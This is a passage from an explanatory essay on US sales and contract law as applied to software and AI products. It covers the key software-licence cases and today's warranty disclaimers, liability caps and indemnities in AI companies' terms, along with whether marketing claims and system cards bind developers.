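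Buyers have a harder time with online services. Elvy cites a 2017 case about VTech toys with online features, in which a federal court dismissed a merchantability claim over a data breach because the claim concerned a defective service. Fortnow and Kim think that a robot or a self-driving car would count as goods but that standalone AI software would not, because it isn't tangible, though they call the line "fuzzy". Their view is hard to reconcile with the PC TuneUp decision if a customer downloads the software, but it seems right for an invoice agent that runs on the developer's own computers, since the furniture maker never receives a copy.

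A court could still apply Article 2 by analogy, as many have done with leases. Fortnow and Kim quote one court that refused to submit to "the tyranny of labels", and they want courts to do the same for AI services where appropriate. Otherwise, ordinary contract law applies, which gives buyers less protection. Gottlieb notes that a seller of goods must deliver a product without defects, while a service provider need only perform substantially. Implied warranties for services are patchy. Texas, for example, recognises one for repairing or modifying existing tangible goods. The furniture maker would probably have to rely on whatever the developer had promised in the contract.

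In 2022 the UCC's sponsors approved amendments on "hybrid" transactions, which combine a sale of goods with services or a licence. Where a state has enacted them, Article 2 governs the transaction if the goods predominate, though other law can still apply to the services. If the goods don't predominate, only Article 2's rules about the goods apply, and only to the goods. Suppose the developer supplied the invoice agent with a $500 document scanner. The software would clearly predominate, so the furniture maker would have an implied warranty on the scanner but no implied warranty under Article 2 on the agent that lost the $80,000. Without the scanner, the amendments wouldn't apply, because a hybrid transaction has to include goods.

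Elvy also points out that companies can contract around the new rule. The parties may agree that Article 2 won't govern the services even when goods predominate. A seller can also put the device and the subscription in separate agreements, which a court must then consider individually.

### What the contract can take away

A buyer who persuades a court that software counts as goods gets Article 2's warranties, but Article 2 also lets sellers disclaim them. Under section 2-316, a seller can disclaim merchantability by using the word "merchantability" conspicuously, and fitness for a particular purpose by a conspicuous written statement. A term is conspicuous if a reasonable person ought to have noticed it, for example because it is in capitals or a contrasting colour. Phrases such as "as is" and "with all faults" generally remove both warranties. Some consumer statutes restrict these disclaimers,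 but business buyers usually can't rely on those statutes.

Express warranties are harder to remove. If the written contract says that the agent pays only into accounts on an approved list, a general disclaimer does not cancel that statement. Oral promises protect the buyer much less. Many contracts contain a merger clause, which states that the document is the parties' entire agreement. A rule of evidence then stops the buyer from using earlier statements to add to it. If a salesperson made the promise about approved accounts during a demonstration and nobody wrote it down, the furniture maker might not be able to use it in court. Fortnow and Kim cite a 2013 case against the truck maker Daimler in which the judge dismissed an express-warranty claim for this reason.

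A seller that leaves a warranty in place can still limit what it owes for breaching it. Section 2-719 lets the parties agree on a remedy, such as repair or a refund, and make it the only one. They can also exclude consequential loss unless the exclusion is unconscionable, which roughly means shockingly harsh or imposed on a buyer who had no meaningful choice.

However, if circumstances cause an exclusive remedy to "fail of its essential purpose", the buyer gets the ordinary remedies back. The usual example is a seller that promises only to repair a product and then can't or won't do it. Suppose the developer had promised only to fix faults in the invoice agent, and after three months of patches the agent was still misdirecting payments. The furniture maker could then claim the $12,000 difference in value. A promise to refund the price is harder to attack this way, because the seller can nearly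 always keep it.

The furniture maker can recover the $80,000 only if the exclusion of consequential loss fails along with the promise to repair. Courts applying the same section have disagreed on this, according to FindLaw's *Protecting Consequential Damages Waivers In Software License Agreements*. In an earlier decision in *Chatlos*, the case about the $46,020 business computer, the Third Circuit held that the promise to repair had failed but the exclusion still applied. Under that approach, the furniture maker would recover about an eighth of its $96,000.

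### How buyers came to accept terms they had not read

A disclaimer works only if it is part of the contract. In the 1980s, software companies often printed their terms on the package or put them inside it, where the buyer might not see them until after paying.

Step-Saver sold computer systems to doctors' and lawyers' offices. In 1986 and 1987 it bought 142 copies of the program Multilink Advanced from The Software Link, whose sales representatives had allegedly said that it worked with 90% of off-the-shelf MS-DOS programs. Step-Saver ordered by telephone and then sent a purchase order, and The Software Link promised to ship and sent an invoice. Neither company mentioned a disclaimer in these exchanges, but each box carried a licence that disclaimed almost every warranty and stated that opening the package meant accepting the terms. Step-Saver's customers began complaining almost immediately,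 and at least twelve sued it.

The Third Circuit held that the disclaimer was not part of the contract. The two companies' conduct had shown that they had a deal, and under section 2-207 a form that arrives later can't materially change a deal between merchants without the other side's consent. The Software Link had twice asked Step-Saver to sign an agreement with similar terms, and it kept selling to Step-Saver after both refusals. The licence offered a refund to anyone who rejected its terms, but the court doubted that this meant much, because a buyer who has already spent time choosing a product and has it on the desk may use it regardless of the terms on the box.

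Five years later, the Seventh Circuit's *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* (1996) reached the opposite result. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling over 3,000 telephone directories into a database, which it sold to the public for about $150 and to businesses for more. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the cheaper version in a shop and resold the data online, although a licence inside the box allowed only non-commercial use. The appeals court disagreed with the trial judge, who had held that a buyer can't agree to hidden terms. It reasoned that a seller may propose a contract that the buyer accepts by using the product after a chance to read the terms and return the product. The box said that a licence applied, and the program displayed the licence on screen and wouldn't run until Zeidenberg accepted it.

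*Step-Saver* and *ProCD* differ mainly on when the contract begins. A disclaimer in the box comes too late if the contract begins with the order, but in time if it begins when the customer starts using the program. In *ProCD*, the Seventh Circuit distinguished *Step-Saver* as a dispute between two businesses with conflicting forms, whereas ProCD's was the only form in its case. Nobody in *ProCD* was complaining about a defect, but the court wrote that if terms in the box didn't count, sellers would have given a broad warranty and would owe consequential damages, which "would drive prices through the ceiling".

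Contreras (2022) traces the shift from these paper licences to terms that users accept by clicking or merely by browsing a website. Clicking removes most of the timing problem, because a customer who has to press "I agree" before opening an account receives the terms in time, whether or not they read them.

Hardly anyone reads software licences. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence, and most of those read only a small part of it.

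### Mortenson v. Timberline

In *MA Mortenson Co. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (2000), the Supreme Court of Washington applied the *ProCD* approach to a business with a large loss. Mortenson, a nationwide construction contractor, had used Timberline's bidding software since at least 1990 to find the cheapest combination of subcontractors for a job. In 1993 Mortenson changed its computer network and needed a newer version, called Precision. It sent a purchase order for eight copies to Timberline's local dealer, and the dealer's president signed it.

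Timberline's licence was on every disk pouch and inside the cover of every manual, and the program's opening screen mentioned it. The licence excluded lost profits and other consequential loss and limited Timberline's liability to the licence fee, all in capital letters. It also offered a refund to customers who did not accept its terms. Mortenson said its staff never saw any of this because the dealer had opened the packages and installed the software, but the dealer remembered it differently.

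That December, Mortenson used the program to prepare a bid for work at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle. On the day of the bid, the program displayed the error message "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the job, and then discovered that the bid was about $1.95 million too low. Mortenson sued for breach of express and implied warranties.

An internal Timberline memo from about seven weeks before Mortenson's order came to light during the lawsuit. It described a bug that appeared only when four conditions were met and concluded that this did not seem to be a major problem. Other customers had apparently run into the bug, and Timberline had sent some of them a newer version. Timberline's lead programmer admitted that following the four steps in the memo could reproduce Mortenson's error message.

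The courts never decided whether the software breached a warranty, because they resolved the case before trial on the basis of the licence. Both sides agreed that Article 2 applied. The trial judge said that the ruling might have been different if the case had arisen in 1985. The state supreme court affirmed by seven votes to two. It held that the purchase order was not the whole contract, in part because it had no merger clause and left some details of support and upgrades open. The licence was part of the contract too, and Mortenson had agreed to its terms by using the software, whether or not anyone there had read them. The court also relied on Mortenson's earlier purchases of licensed software from Timberline and on undisputed evidence that the whole industry used such licences.

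Mortenson argued that the limit on damages was unconscionable because Timberline had not disclosed the bug. The majority replied that a hidden defect discovered after the sale doesn't make a standard limit unconscionable, especially for an innovative product such as software. The terms were easy to see, and Mortenson was an experienced business.

Justice Sanders, dissenting, thought that the contract was complete when the dealer signed the purchase order. The licence was then only a proposal to change the contract, which Mortenson would have had to accept. If Timberline needed these terms, it could have raised them before shipping. The dissent has the better reading of the earlier cases. *ProCD* involved only one form, but Mortenson had sent a detailed order of its own, much as Step-Saver had. The majority answered that Mortenson was the end user of the software, while Step-Saver was a reseller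 that had twice refused to sign similar terms. That difference is real, but it doesn't explain why the contract was still incomplete after the dealer signed the order.

Even without the licence's limit on damages, Mortenson might have lost most of its claim under the rule on preventable losses, because 19 error messages in a day were a good reason to check the bid by hand. Because of the limit, the court did not have to compare Mortenson's carelessness with Timberline's decision to sell a program it knew had a bug.

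It also left Timberline with little financial reason to warn its customers. If the copies had cost $20,000 in total, Timberline would have borne at most about 1% of the loss. In the model of the invoice developer, a developer with a share that low spends nothing on reliability. Timberline did send a newer version to some of the customers who had noticed the problem, as we would expect from a company that cares about its reputation but pays almost nothing for losses.

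### Reforms that did not take hold

While the courts were deciding these cases, the bodies that draft the UCC tried to write separate rules for software, first as a new Article 2B and then, in 1999, as a separate model law called the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA). UCITA covered computer information directly, which would have ended the argument over whether software counts as goods. It included an implied warranty of merchantability for some software, which sellers could disclaim, and it adopted the *ProCD* approach to terms that arrive after purchase. *Software Contracting* (2016) reports that only Virginia and Maryland enacted it.

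Software companies lost less from UCITA's failure than we might expect. The *Mortenson* majority cited UCITA as evidence that most authorities already favoured *ProCD*, so judges gave sellers the contract rule they wanted. The drafters also approved an amendment to Article 2 that would have excluded "information" from the definition of goods. State legislatures largely ignored the amendment, which Hardwick (2004) expected to leave a lot of uncertainty about what Article 2 covered.

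The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, approved its *Principles of the Law of Software Contracts* in 2009. The principles cover software contracts whether the deal is a sale or a licence, and whether or not software counts as goods. Because they are not a statute, they bind nobody unless a court adopts them. Their boldest provision is an implied warranty, which the seller can't disclaim, that the software has no material hidden defects that the seller knew about at the time of the transfer.

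This warranty closely fits Mortenson's case, since Timberline's memo shows that the company knew about the bug before it shipped the software, and Mortenson did not. Timberline could have argued that a bug needing four unusual conditions was not material. Even if Mortenson had won that point, the warranty would have been worth little unless the court had also set aside the limit on damages.

The warranty should encourage sellers to disclose the defects they know about, which costs little and lets customers work around them. It does less to encourage testing, because a seller that finds more bugs may owe more, while one that doesn't look can truthfully say it didn't know. Ordinary warranties avoid this problem because they cover even defects the seller never discovered.

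By 2015, Gottlieb reported, no court had cited the principles as authority in a software dispute. Gottlieb proposed that courts apply them whenever software is a substantial part of a contract, so judges would not have to decide whether the software is a good or a service.

### The case for disclaimers

The software industry has serious reasons to avoid giving warranties. Programs are complicated, and they run alongside other programs the seller has never seen. A founder of The Software Link testified in *Step-Saver* that complete compatibility is almost impossible. Customers also use a general program such as a spreadsheet for very different things, so the earlier argument about insuring everyone at a single price applies here too. Courts have some sympathy for the industry. The *Mortenson* majority quoted an earlier decision about boat engines, which held that certainty about who bears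 a risk matters most when goods are experimental and their performance is hard to predict.

Complexity is a weak reason for disclaiming merchantability, because that warranty has never required perfection. In *Step-Saver*, for example, Step-Saver also sued Wyse, which made the terminals in its systems. When the terminals ran Multilink Advanced, their indicator for capital letters could be wrong, so a user might type a whole document in what looked like capitals and print it in lower case. Wyse won. Its terminals met the industry standard, it had sold more than a million of them, and its two main rivals' terminals had the same problem.

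A software seller whose product is about as buggy as its competitors' has a good defence even without a disclaimer. The warranty therefore gives companies little incentive to fix a fault that all competing products share.

The argument about varied uses is stronger, but it supports excluding or limiting consequential loss rather than disclaiming everything. It also applies to some products better than others. Timberline, for example, sold contractors a program for preparing construction bids, so it knew roughly what a serious error could cost.

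In *ProCD*, the Seventh Circuit reasoned that terms are part of the product, and that if buyers want better ones, a competitor can offer them at a higher price. Software would cost more if sellers paid for the losses it causes, but customers already bear those losses. Competition will produce better terms only if enough buyers notice the terms, and the figures on who opens licences suggest that very few do.

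In *What's in a Standard Form Contract?*, Marotta-Wurgler (2007) scored 647 software licences against the legal rules that apply where a contract doesn't address an issue. Nearly all the licences favoured the seller overall. A follow-up study (Marotta-Wurgler, 2008) found that companies offered similar terms whether their markets were concentrated or competitive and whether their market shares were large or small, so monopoly power doesn't seem to be the main cause of seller-friendly terms. The terms could be similar because they are efficient, or because buyers ignore them and no seller gains anything by improving them.

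*Defeating the Empire of Forms* (Hoffman, 2023) offers a more mundane explanation than exploitation or efficiency. Digital contracts cost almost nothing to copy and distribute, so companies attach them to everything with little thought about whether each one is worth having. If Hoffman is right, we shouldn't assume that a standard disclaimer reflects anyone's judgment about who can best prevent a loss.

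In the *Step-Saver* case, the Third Circuit considered warnings about the software industry's future and was "not persuaded" that making companies stand behind their statements would destroy them. But the court was referring to statements the sellers had actually made, and liability for those is easier to defend than liability for every implied promise.

In a 1997 article, the lawyer Robert Gomulkiewicz called the implied warranty of merchantability "A Warranty No One Dares to Give". Software sellers routinely disclaim it, so it gives customers almost no protection. Gomulkiewicz proposed changing the warranty into one that software companies would be willing to give. A promise that a program will do substantially what its manual describes, for example, covers less than merchantability, but a seller that makes this promise has to pay when the program falls short. A narrow promise could therefore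 do more for reliability than a broader warranty that sellers disclaim.

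## What do AI companies promise and disclaim in their contracts today?

OpenAI's *Business Terms* of November 2023 warranted that its services would "conform in all material respects" with their documentation, and the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement repeats the promise. This is roughly the narrow promise that Gomulkiewicz wanted software companies to make. People who use ChatGPT as individuals get no such warranty. Business and individual customers both bear most of the loss when the system makes a costly mistake.

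### Terms for consumers

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (effective January 1, 2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective October 8, 2025) both provide the service "as is" and disclaim warranties of merchantability and fitness by name. Anthropic also disclaims accuracy and reliability. OpenAI excludes consequential loss and limits its total liability to $100 or the customer's last 12 months of fees, whichever is greater. Anthropic's limit is six months of fees, with the same $100 minimum. A customer who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic.

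Anthropic's terms exclude direct damages as well, which would include the reduced value of the service itself. Read literally, the exclusion leaves nothing for the cap to limit, but it applies only as far as the law allows, so the cap protects Anthropic if a court refuses to enforce the exclusion. Neither clause would matter in most disputes, because a customer must first show that the company broke a promise, and these contracts contain almost no promises about quality.

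### Who has to check the work

OpenAI's consumer terms require users to check outputs for accuracy before using or sharing them, with human review where appropriate. Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs or "Actions" without independently confirming that they are accurate. Actions are things the service does on a user's behalf, such as operating other software. Anthropic makes users responsible for all Actions and warns that they may not "operate as you intended".

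This arrangement suits a draft letter, which someone can read before sending, better than it suits an agent. Checking a payment after an agent has sent it can reveal a loss but not prevent it, so the user would have to approve each payment in advance.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, cover agents in more detail. Customers decide what access and authority to give an agent and are responsible for what it does, including any purchases and payments. They must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes setting limits and reviewing the agent's actions. They must also monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider. These terms also apply to business customers and override the main contract if the two conflict.

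Sales law leaves open how much checking a buyer of a supposedly independent agent should do, and OpenAI's clause gives the company a strong argument that the buyer should have done more. A deployer that let an agent send $80,000 without a second approval would struggle to show that its oversight matched the possible consequences. This duty of oversight is reasonable in itself, since anyone who gives software access to a bank account should set a spending limit. But the section on agents does not require OpenAI to make them reliable enough for the tasks it sells them for.

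### Terms for businesses

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement excludes consequential and incidental loss and caps each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. Neither limit applies to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If OpenAI breaches its security or confidentiality commitments, the customer can claim consequential loss, but only up to the cap. OpenAI therefore accepts more responsibility for leaking a customer's data than for giving the customer a wrong answer. The agreement says both limits apply even if a remedy fails of its essential purpose, an argument that buyers of defective software have used to escape such limits.

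The documentation warranty probably covers few of the mistakes that customers worry about. OpenAI writes the documentation, and the agreement disclaims any promise that "customer content", which includes the model's outputs, will be accurate. Suppose that, according to the documentation, a function returns an account number in a certain format. A customer has a claim if the function keeps returning it in another format, but probably not if it returns the wrong number in the right format.

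A newer version of the agreement took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. ConductAtlas quotes the agreement's exclusion of consequential loss, and a machine-written summary on the same page reports a 12-month cap and mandatory arbitration. Other contracts cap liability at a fixed amount. OpenAI's *Merchant Feed Terms of Service*, for example, limit the company's liability to merchants to $1,000.

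| | OpenAI, consumers | Anthropic, consumers | OpenAI, businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | January 1, 2026 | October 8, 2025 | May 2025 |
| Promise about quality | None | None | Material conformity with documentation |
| Excluded losses | Consequential and other indirect loss | Direct and indirect loss | Consequential and other indirect loss, with exceptions |
| Cap | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees, with exceptions |
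| Disputes | Individual arbitration, with an opt-out | Courts in San Francisco | Arbitration |

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* govern business use of its models. The version dated June 17, 2025 was still online on October 21, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. Anthropic lists its tool Claude Cowork under these terms for people on company plans, but under its consumer terms for people on individual plans. A bookkeeper who used Cowork on an individual plan to pay the furniture maker's suppliers would therefore be subject to the consumer terms, which cap Anthropic's liability at six months' fees, regardless of the size of the payments.

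### Arbitration and class actions

OpenAI's consumer terms require arbitration, in which a private decision-maker resolves a dispute instead of a court. They also prohibit class actions, which let many customers sue together and make it worthwhile to pursue losses too small to claim individually. Before arbitration, customers must spend up to 60 days trying to settle informally. They can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and they can always take an individual claim to a small claims court.

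The terms also contain a procedure for mass claims. If 25 or more customers with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days of each other, the arbitration provider groups them into batches of up to 50, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. This is cheaper than arbitrating each claim separately. But if a million users each lost $31.43 on unwanted eggs, as Geoffrey Fowler did, and all filed claims, the provider would need at least 20,000 batches.

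Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause or class waiver. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge in California narrowed a proposed class action over how Anthropic advertised the usage allowed on Claude's top plans, but let the case proceed. The commercial terms for business customers seem to require arbitration and include a class waiver, according to ConductAtlas's machine-written summary. A class waiver matters less to a business with one large claim, such as the furniture maker's.

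### How typical these terms are

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) studied the consumer terms of Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as of November 6, 2025. All six companies disclaimed warranties, whether or not the customer paid, and none gave any assurance of accuracy, performance or stability. None clearly described its service's features, so a customer would have trouble showing that the service had failed to deliver what the contract promised.

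Two annotators read each service's terms separately and answered 59 questions. Their answers differed in 86 cases across the six services, and in 57 of those only one annotator had reported anything. A colleague with experience of legal terms then settled the differences with each pair. This fair amount of disagreement matters little for the finding on disclaimers, because companies print them in capital letters. Pandit and colleagues took the position of a consumer in the EU, where some of these clauses may not be enforceable, and they left out business contracts.

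Coding tools follow the same pattern. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 documents covering nine tools, including GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini Code Assist, in the versions online on February 12, 2026. Two researchers classified each document's terms on ownership, responsibility, use of data and delegated use. The providers generally let customers own the generated code but made them responsible for whether it was correct and lawful. GitHub, for example, requires users to make sure that Copilot's suggestions do not break the law or infringe anyone's rights.

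The tools differ more in what customers must do if an outsider sues the provider. Replit requires customers to cover any loss it incurs because of their use of the platform. Cursor's clause is narrower and covers unauthorised use, violations of law or of other people's rights, and content the customer submitted. Treude argues that all these contracts treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, however much the agent did by itself. That makes sense for a tool that suggests one line of code at a time, but less sense for an agent that plans and makes a long series of changes.

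Business contracts are more varied. In 2025 the lawyer Olga Mack published figures from TermScout, which rates technology contracts, comparing AI vendors with online software sellers generally.

| Share of contracts in which the vendor | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
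| Caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| Covers customers against intellectual property claims | 33% | 58% |

The two 17% figures measure different promises (Mack, 2025, *Strategies for Negotiating AI Vendor Contracts*). Only the documentation figure concerns how well the product works. By this measure, OpenAI's warranty is unusually generous for an AI vendor, although most sellers of ordinary online software do not offer such a warranty either.

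These figures deserve some caution because Mack had only limited access to anonymised data from "thousands of IT services agreements" and does not report how many came from AI vendors or how TermScout chose them. If the AI vendors were younger or smaller than the other companies, this could explain part of the gap. Mack also writes in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* that AI vendors often set their caps below industry norms. The percentages can't support this, because they show how many contracts have a cap, not how high the caps are. The percentage of contracts with a cap is quite similar for AI vendors and other software companies.

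Large companies can negotiate their own terms, so standard contracts may understate how well AI customers are protected. Bloomberg Law's *AI’s Risks Fly Under Contract Drafters’ Radar* (2026) searched more than 670 negotiated technology service and development agreements, all publicly filed and signed since the start of 2023, and found that terms specific to AI were rare. Some of these deals may have involved little AI. In deals that did involve AI but lacked such terms, general clauses written for ordinary software would decide who pays for an AI system's mistake.

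### What has changed since 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI in October 2023. All five supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties and excluded most kinds of damages. Four limited their liability to $200 or less, or to the price the customer had paid. The institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) used these findings to argue against proposals that the EU's AI Act regulate only the companies at the end of the supply chain. Supporters of this approach expected those companies to demand guarantees from the developers of the underlying models. The institute replied that developers were giving none, and that smaller deployers probably lacked the bargaining power to get them.

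The institute had looked at OpenAI's general Terms of Use. The business terms with the documentation warranty are dated November 14, 2023 in OpenAI's archive, less than three weeks after the institute last updated its table. In these terms, OpenAI also promised to protect customers against intellectual property claims.

Anthropic has changed its terms more. In 2023 it required businesses using its models through its API to cover it against almost any claim related to that use, even if they had followed all its rules. The clause ConductAtlas quotes from the commercial terms is narrower and now requires customers to cover claims about data they supplied, or about use that violated Anthropic's usage policy or other restrictions.

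Anthropic revises its usage policy every year. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on November 12, clarifies the requirements for high-risk uses in areas such as health and finance. A deployer that ignores these requirements may have to pay for Anthropic's defence if someone is harmed and sues. This gives deployers a financial reason to use the models carefully, but it does not make the models themselves more reliable.

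### Copyright, the main exception

AI companies do accept some large risks through indemnities. An indemnity is a promise to cover what someone else owes to a third party, usually including the cost of the lawsuit. Suppose the furniture maker publishes an AI-written brochure and a magazine sues, claiming the text copies one of its articles. If an indemnity applies, the AI company takes over the defence and pays any damages.

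Anthropic announced its first copyright indemnity for business customers on December 19, 2023, and it took effect on January 1, 2024, according to Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. The clause that ConductAtlas quotes covers claims that a customer's paid and authorised use, or the resulting outputs, violated someone's intellectual property. It also covers claims about the data Anthropic used to train the model. OpenAI's indemnity covers the outputs of customers who use its API or ChatGPT Enterprise. Under the May 2025 agreement, this indemnity has no liability cap, and OpenAI can't materially reduce it without the customer's written consent.

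Consumers do not get this protection. Anthropic's consumer terms instead require users to indemnify the company against claims arising from their use of the service, and OpenAI's require the same of businesses that use the consumer version.

OpenAI's indemnity has six exclusions. It does not apply if

- the customer knew or should have known that the output was infringing or likely to infringe,
- the customer disabled, ignored or did not use relevant filters, citations or safety features,
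- someone modified the output or combined it with products from elsewhere,
- the customer had no right to use the material it put in,
- the claim concerns trademarks and the customer's use of the output in trade, or
- the output came from a third party's content.

Beta services are also excluded, as is a feature for creating synthetic voices that ConductAtlas reports OpenAI added to its terms in October 2026. Most of the exclusions give customers a sensible reason to be careful. The exclusion for modified output could be a serious gap, because businesses rarely publish a draft without editing it. Read literally, it might leave the furniture maker without cover after a designer rewrote two sentences of the brochure.

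Unpredictability alone doesn't explain why AI companies cover some errors but refuse to cover others. Mack reports that vendors argue they cannot give firm performance warranties because their models are probabilistic. But OpenAI covers the risk that its model will reproduce a protected text, without a cap, even though no developer can be certain that this will never happen.

Priest's investment theory explains this better. The developer chose the training data, which customers cannot inspect, and can build filters that stop a model from repeating protected text. By contrast, the damage from a wrong payment depends heavily on how much money the customer lets the agent handle. Developers may also be acting out of self-interest. Copyright owners often sue them over training data anyway, so defending customers in similar cases may add little to their costs, and it reassures buyers who might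 otherwise stay away.

Only a third of the AI vendors in TermScout's data offer an indemnity for intellectual property claims. This fits the investment theory fairly well, because many vendors build on models that other companies trained, so they can't control what went into them.

A developer could similarly promise to repay any money that its agent sends to an account outside the approved list, provided that the deployer kept the list up to date and left the second approval switched on. To price that promise, the developer would need to know how often its agent sends money to unapproved accounts under those conditions.

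### Who loses the $80,000

If the developer of the invoice agent had copied OpenAI's May 2025 business terms, the furniture maker's recovery would depend mainly on whether the error contradicted the agent's documentation and whether the $80,000 counts as consequential loss. We have assumed that it does, but the furniture maker could argue that the loss is direct, because the whole purpose of the agent is to send money to the right account. If that argument succeeded, the furniture maker could recover at most the $30,000 it paid for the agent.

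| Contract and outcome | Developer pays | Furniture maker bears |
|---|---|---|
| No disclaimers or limits | $96,000 | $0 |
| Documentation breached, $80,000 counts as direct loss | $30,000 | $66,000 |
| Documentation breached, $80,000 counts as consequential loss | $12,000 | $84,000 |
| Documentation not breached | $0 | $96,000 |

The last two rows are the most likely. If the furniture maker had used OpenAI's agent features instead of buying an invoice agent, it would probably bear the whole loss, because OpenAI's service terms make the customer responsible for transactions made on its behalf.

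In the earlier model, a developer that owes only the $12,000 expects to pay an eighth of all losses. It therefore spends about $220,000 on reliability, compared with $2.3 million under full liability, and its agent still misdirects 0.8% of payments. If only half its customers claim, its expected share of losses falls to about 6% and it spends nothing on reliability, unless it worries about its reputation.

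If a developer built the agent on OpenAI's model and offered better terms, it would owe the furniture maker $96,000 but could recover at most a year's fees from OpenAI, and only if the model had failed to match its documentation. The May 2025 agreement would also require the developer to indemnify OpenAI if an outsider, such as the timber supplier, sued over the agent. The developer would be liable to its customers for errors in a model that it did not train and may have little ability to fix.

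## Do public claims about an AI system bind the company that makes them?

AI companies promise far more on their websites than in their contracts. A developer may advertise its agent's accuracy, post videos of it at work and publish its scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It may also release a system card, a report on how it tested a model and what risks it found. Some developers also publish a behaviour specification, which describes how they intend their models to act.

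A company's public statement about an AI system could contain an express warranty. The buyer has to show that the statement was more than mere praise ("puffery") and that it became part of the basis of the bargain. The contract must also not have displaced it through a valid disclaimer or a merger clause. So far, buyers of AI products have had more success with claims for misrepresentation and under consumer-protection statutes than with warranty claims.

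### Fact, forecast or praise

The table classifies four statements by companies selling AI products. *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026), by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes the claims by Workado, which sells a detector of AI-written text, and DoNotPay, which sells a legal chatbot. Tesla's two statements, both from 2016, appear in Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face False Advertising Claims it Misled Buyers About Self-Driving* (2024).

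| Statement | Type | What would show that it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Workado: the detector is over 98% accurate | Fact about performance | A test on texts whose origin is known |
| Tesla: its new cars have "full self-driving hardware" | Fact about the product | Proof that no software could make the hardware sufficient |
| Tesla: its cars will drive themselves across the country by the end of next year | Forecast, or possibly a promise | The date passing without the drive |
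| DoNotPay: the "world's first robot lawyer" | Mostly praise | Very little |

Workado's accuracy claim about its detector is the easiest to enforce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, said the detector was 53% accurate in testing. A customer could show a gap that large with 20 texts, because the detector would classify about 11 correctly instead of the 19 or 20 implied by Workado's claim.

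Tesla's forecast is harder to classify. Section 2-313 covers promises as well as facts, so it could be a warranty if a buyer reasonably took it as a commitment about the car on sale, but not if Tesla was only predicting its engineers' progress. DoNotPay's slogan is vague, but the company also claimed that its chatbot could work at the level of a human lawyer, which is much closer to a statement of fact.

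Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, report that a court let investors sue the robotaxi company Cruise over its executives' claim that its cars had "Level 4" autonomy, a category in an engineering standard, but not over their claim that the cars were "fully driverless". Investors would have understood "fully driverless" to mean only that the cars had no safety driver, whereas "Level 4" had a definition the court could check the cars against. This was a securities case, but a court deciding whether a statement is a warranty would look for the same kind of benchmark. A developer therefore takes a greater risk by saying that a system "scores 80% on" a named test than by advertising its "state-of-the-art reasoning".

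### Aims and results

Behaviour specifications, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and the constitution Anthropic publishes for Claude, contain mostly statements of aim. If a developer writes that its model should not deceive users, the statement is true as long as the developer has that aim, even when the model deceives someone. A buyer who wants a warranty of honesty needs a statement about what the model does.

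Some sentences in these documents are statements of fact about what the company did, for example that it trained the model on the specification or tested it for deception before release. Those statements are false if the company skipped the work. But the buyer would still have to prove how much less the model was worth without that work, which could be difficult if the model otherwise worked well.

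System cards usually report past results. Suppose the developer of the invoice agent reports that the agent resisted 97 of 100 attempts to trick it into paying a fraudster. That statement stays true even if the agent falls for the first attempt at the furniture maker's office. The furniture maker would have to argue that the figure described the product it was buying. Its case would be fair if the developer had quoted the figure in a sales meeting and the test resembled real invoice fraud, but weak if the developer had warned in the card that results might differ in use.

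Demonstrations may be better for buyers, because section 2-313 also covers samples and models. If the developer shows the agent reading ten handwritten invoices, the delivered agent should be able to read similar ones. Loeb & Loeb advises companies to have lawyers review demonstration videos for hand-picked outputs and edited response times. Google unlisted a video of its Gemini model after an inquiry by the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's self-regulatory body.

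A candid system card can also protect the developer. If the developer states in the card that the agent misdirects one payment in 200, a customer whose agent has that error rate has no express warranty claim, because the agent matches its description.

### Reaching the buyer and surviving the contract

The rule that an advertisement the buyer never saw is not part of the bargain could defeat many claims based on system cards, which are long and technical and which many buyers probably don't read. This is rather lopsided, because a software licence can bind customers who never opened it, even though they may get no rights from a system card they didn't read.

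Plaintiffs can more easily show that buyers saw a company's claims when the company sells directly. In the litigation over Tesla's driver assistance, the court noted that Tesla does not pay for traditional advertising. Tesla reaches customers through its website, its social media accounts and Elon Musk's personal Twitter account (Tushnet, 2025, *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*).

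Even a factual claim that the buyer read may not bind the seller, because a merger clause in the contract may exclude statements that appear only on a website. In a New York lawsuit over a crash and fire, for example, Tesla submitted its order agreement and limited warranty to show that it had disclaimed all other warranties, according to a document published by the New York Courts.

The furniture maker can avoid most of these problems by copying the claim about approved accounts into its purchase order and having the developer sign it. Few consumers can do that with a monthly subscription. (Statements that an AI agent itself makes to customers raise further questions, about who authorised them.)

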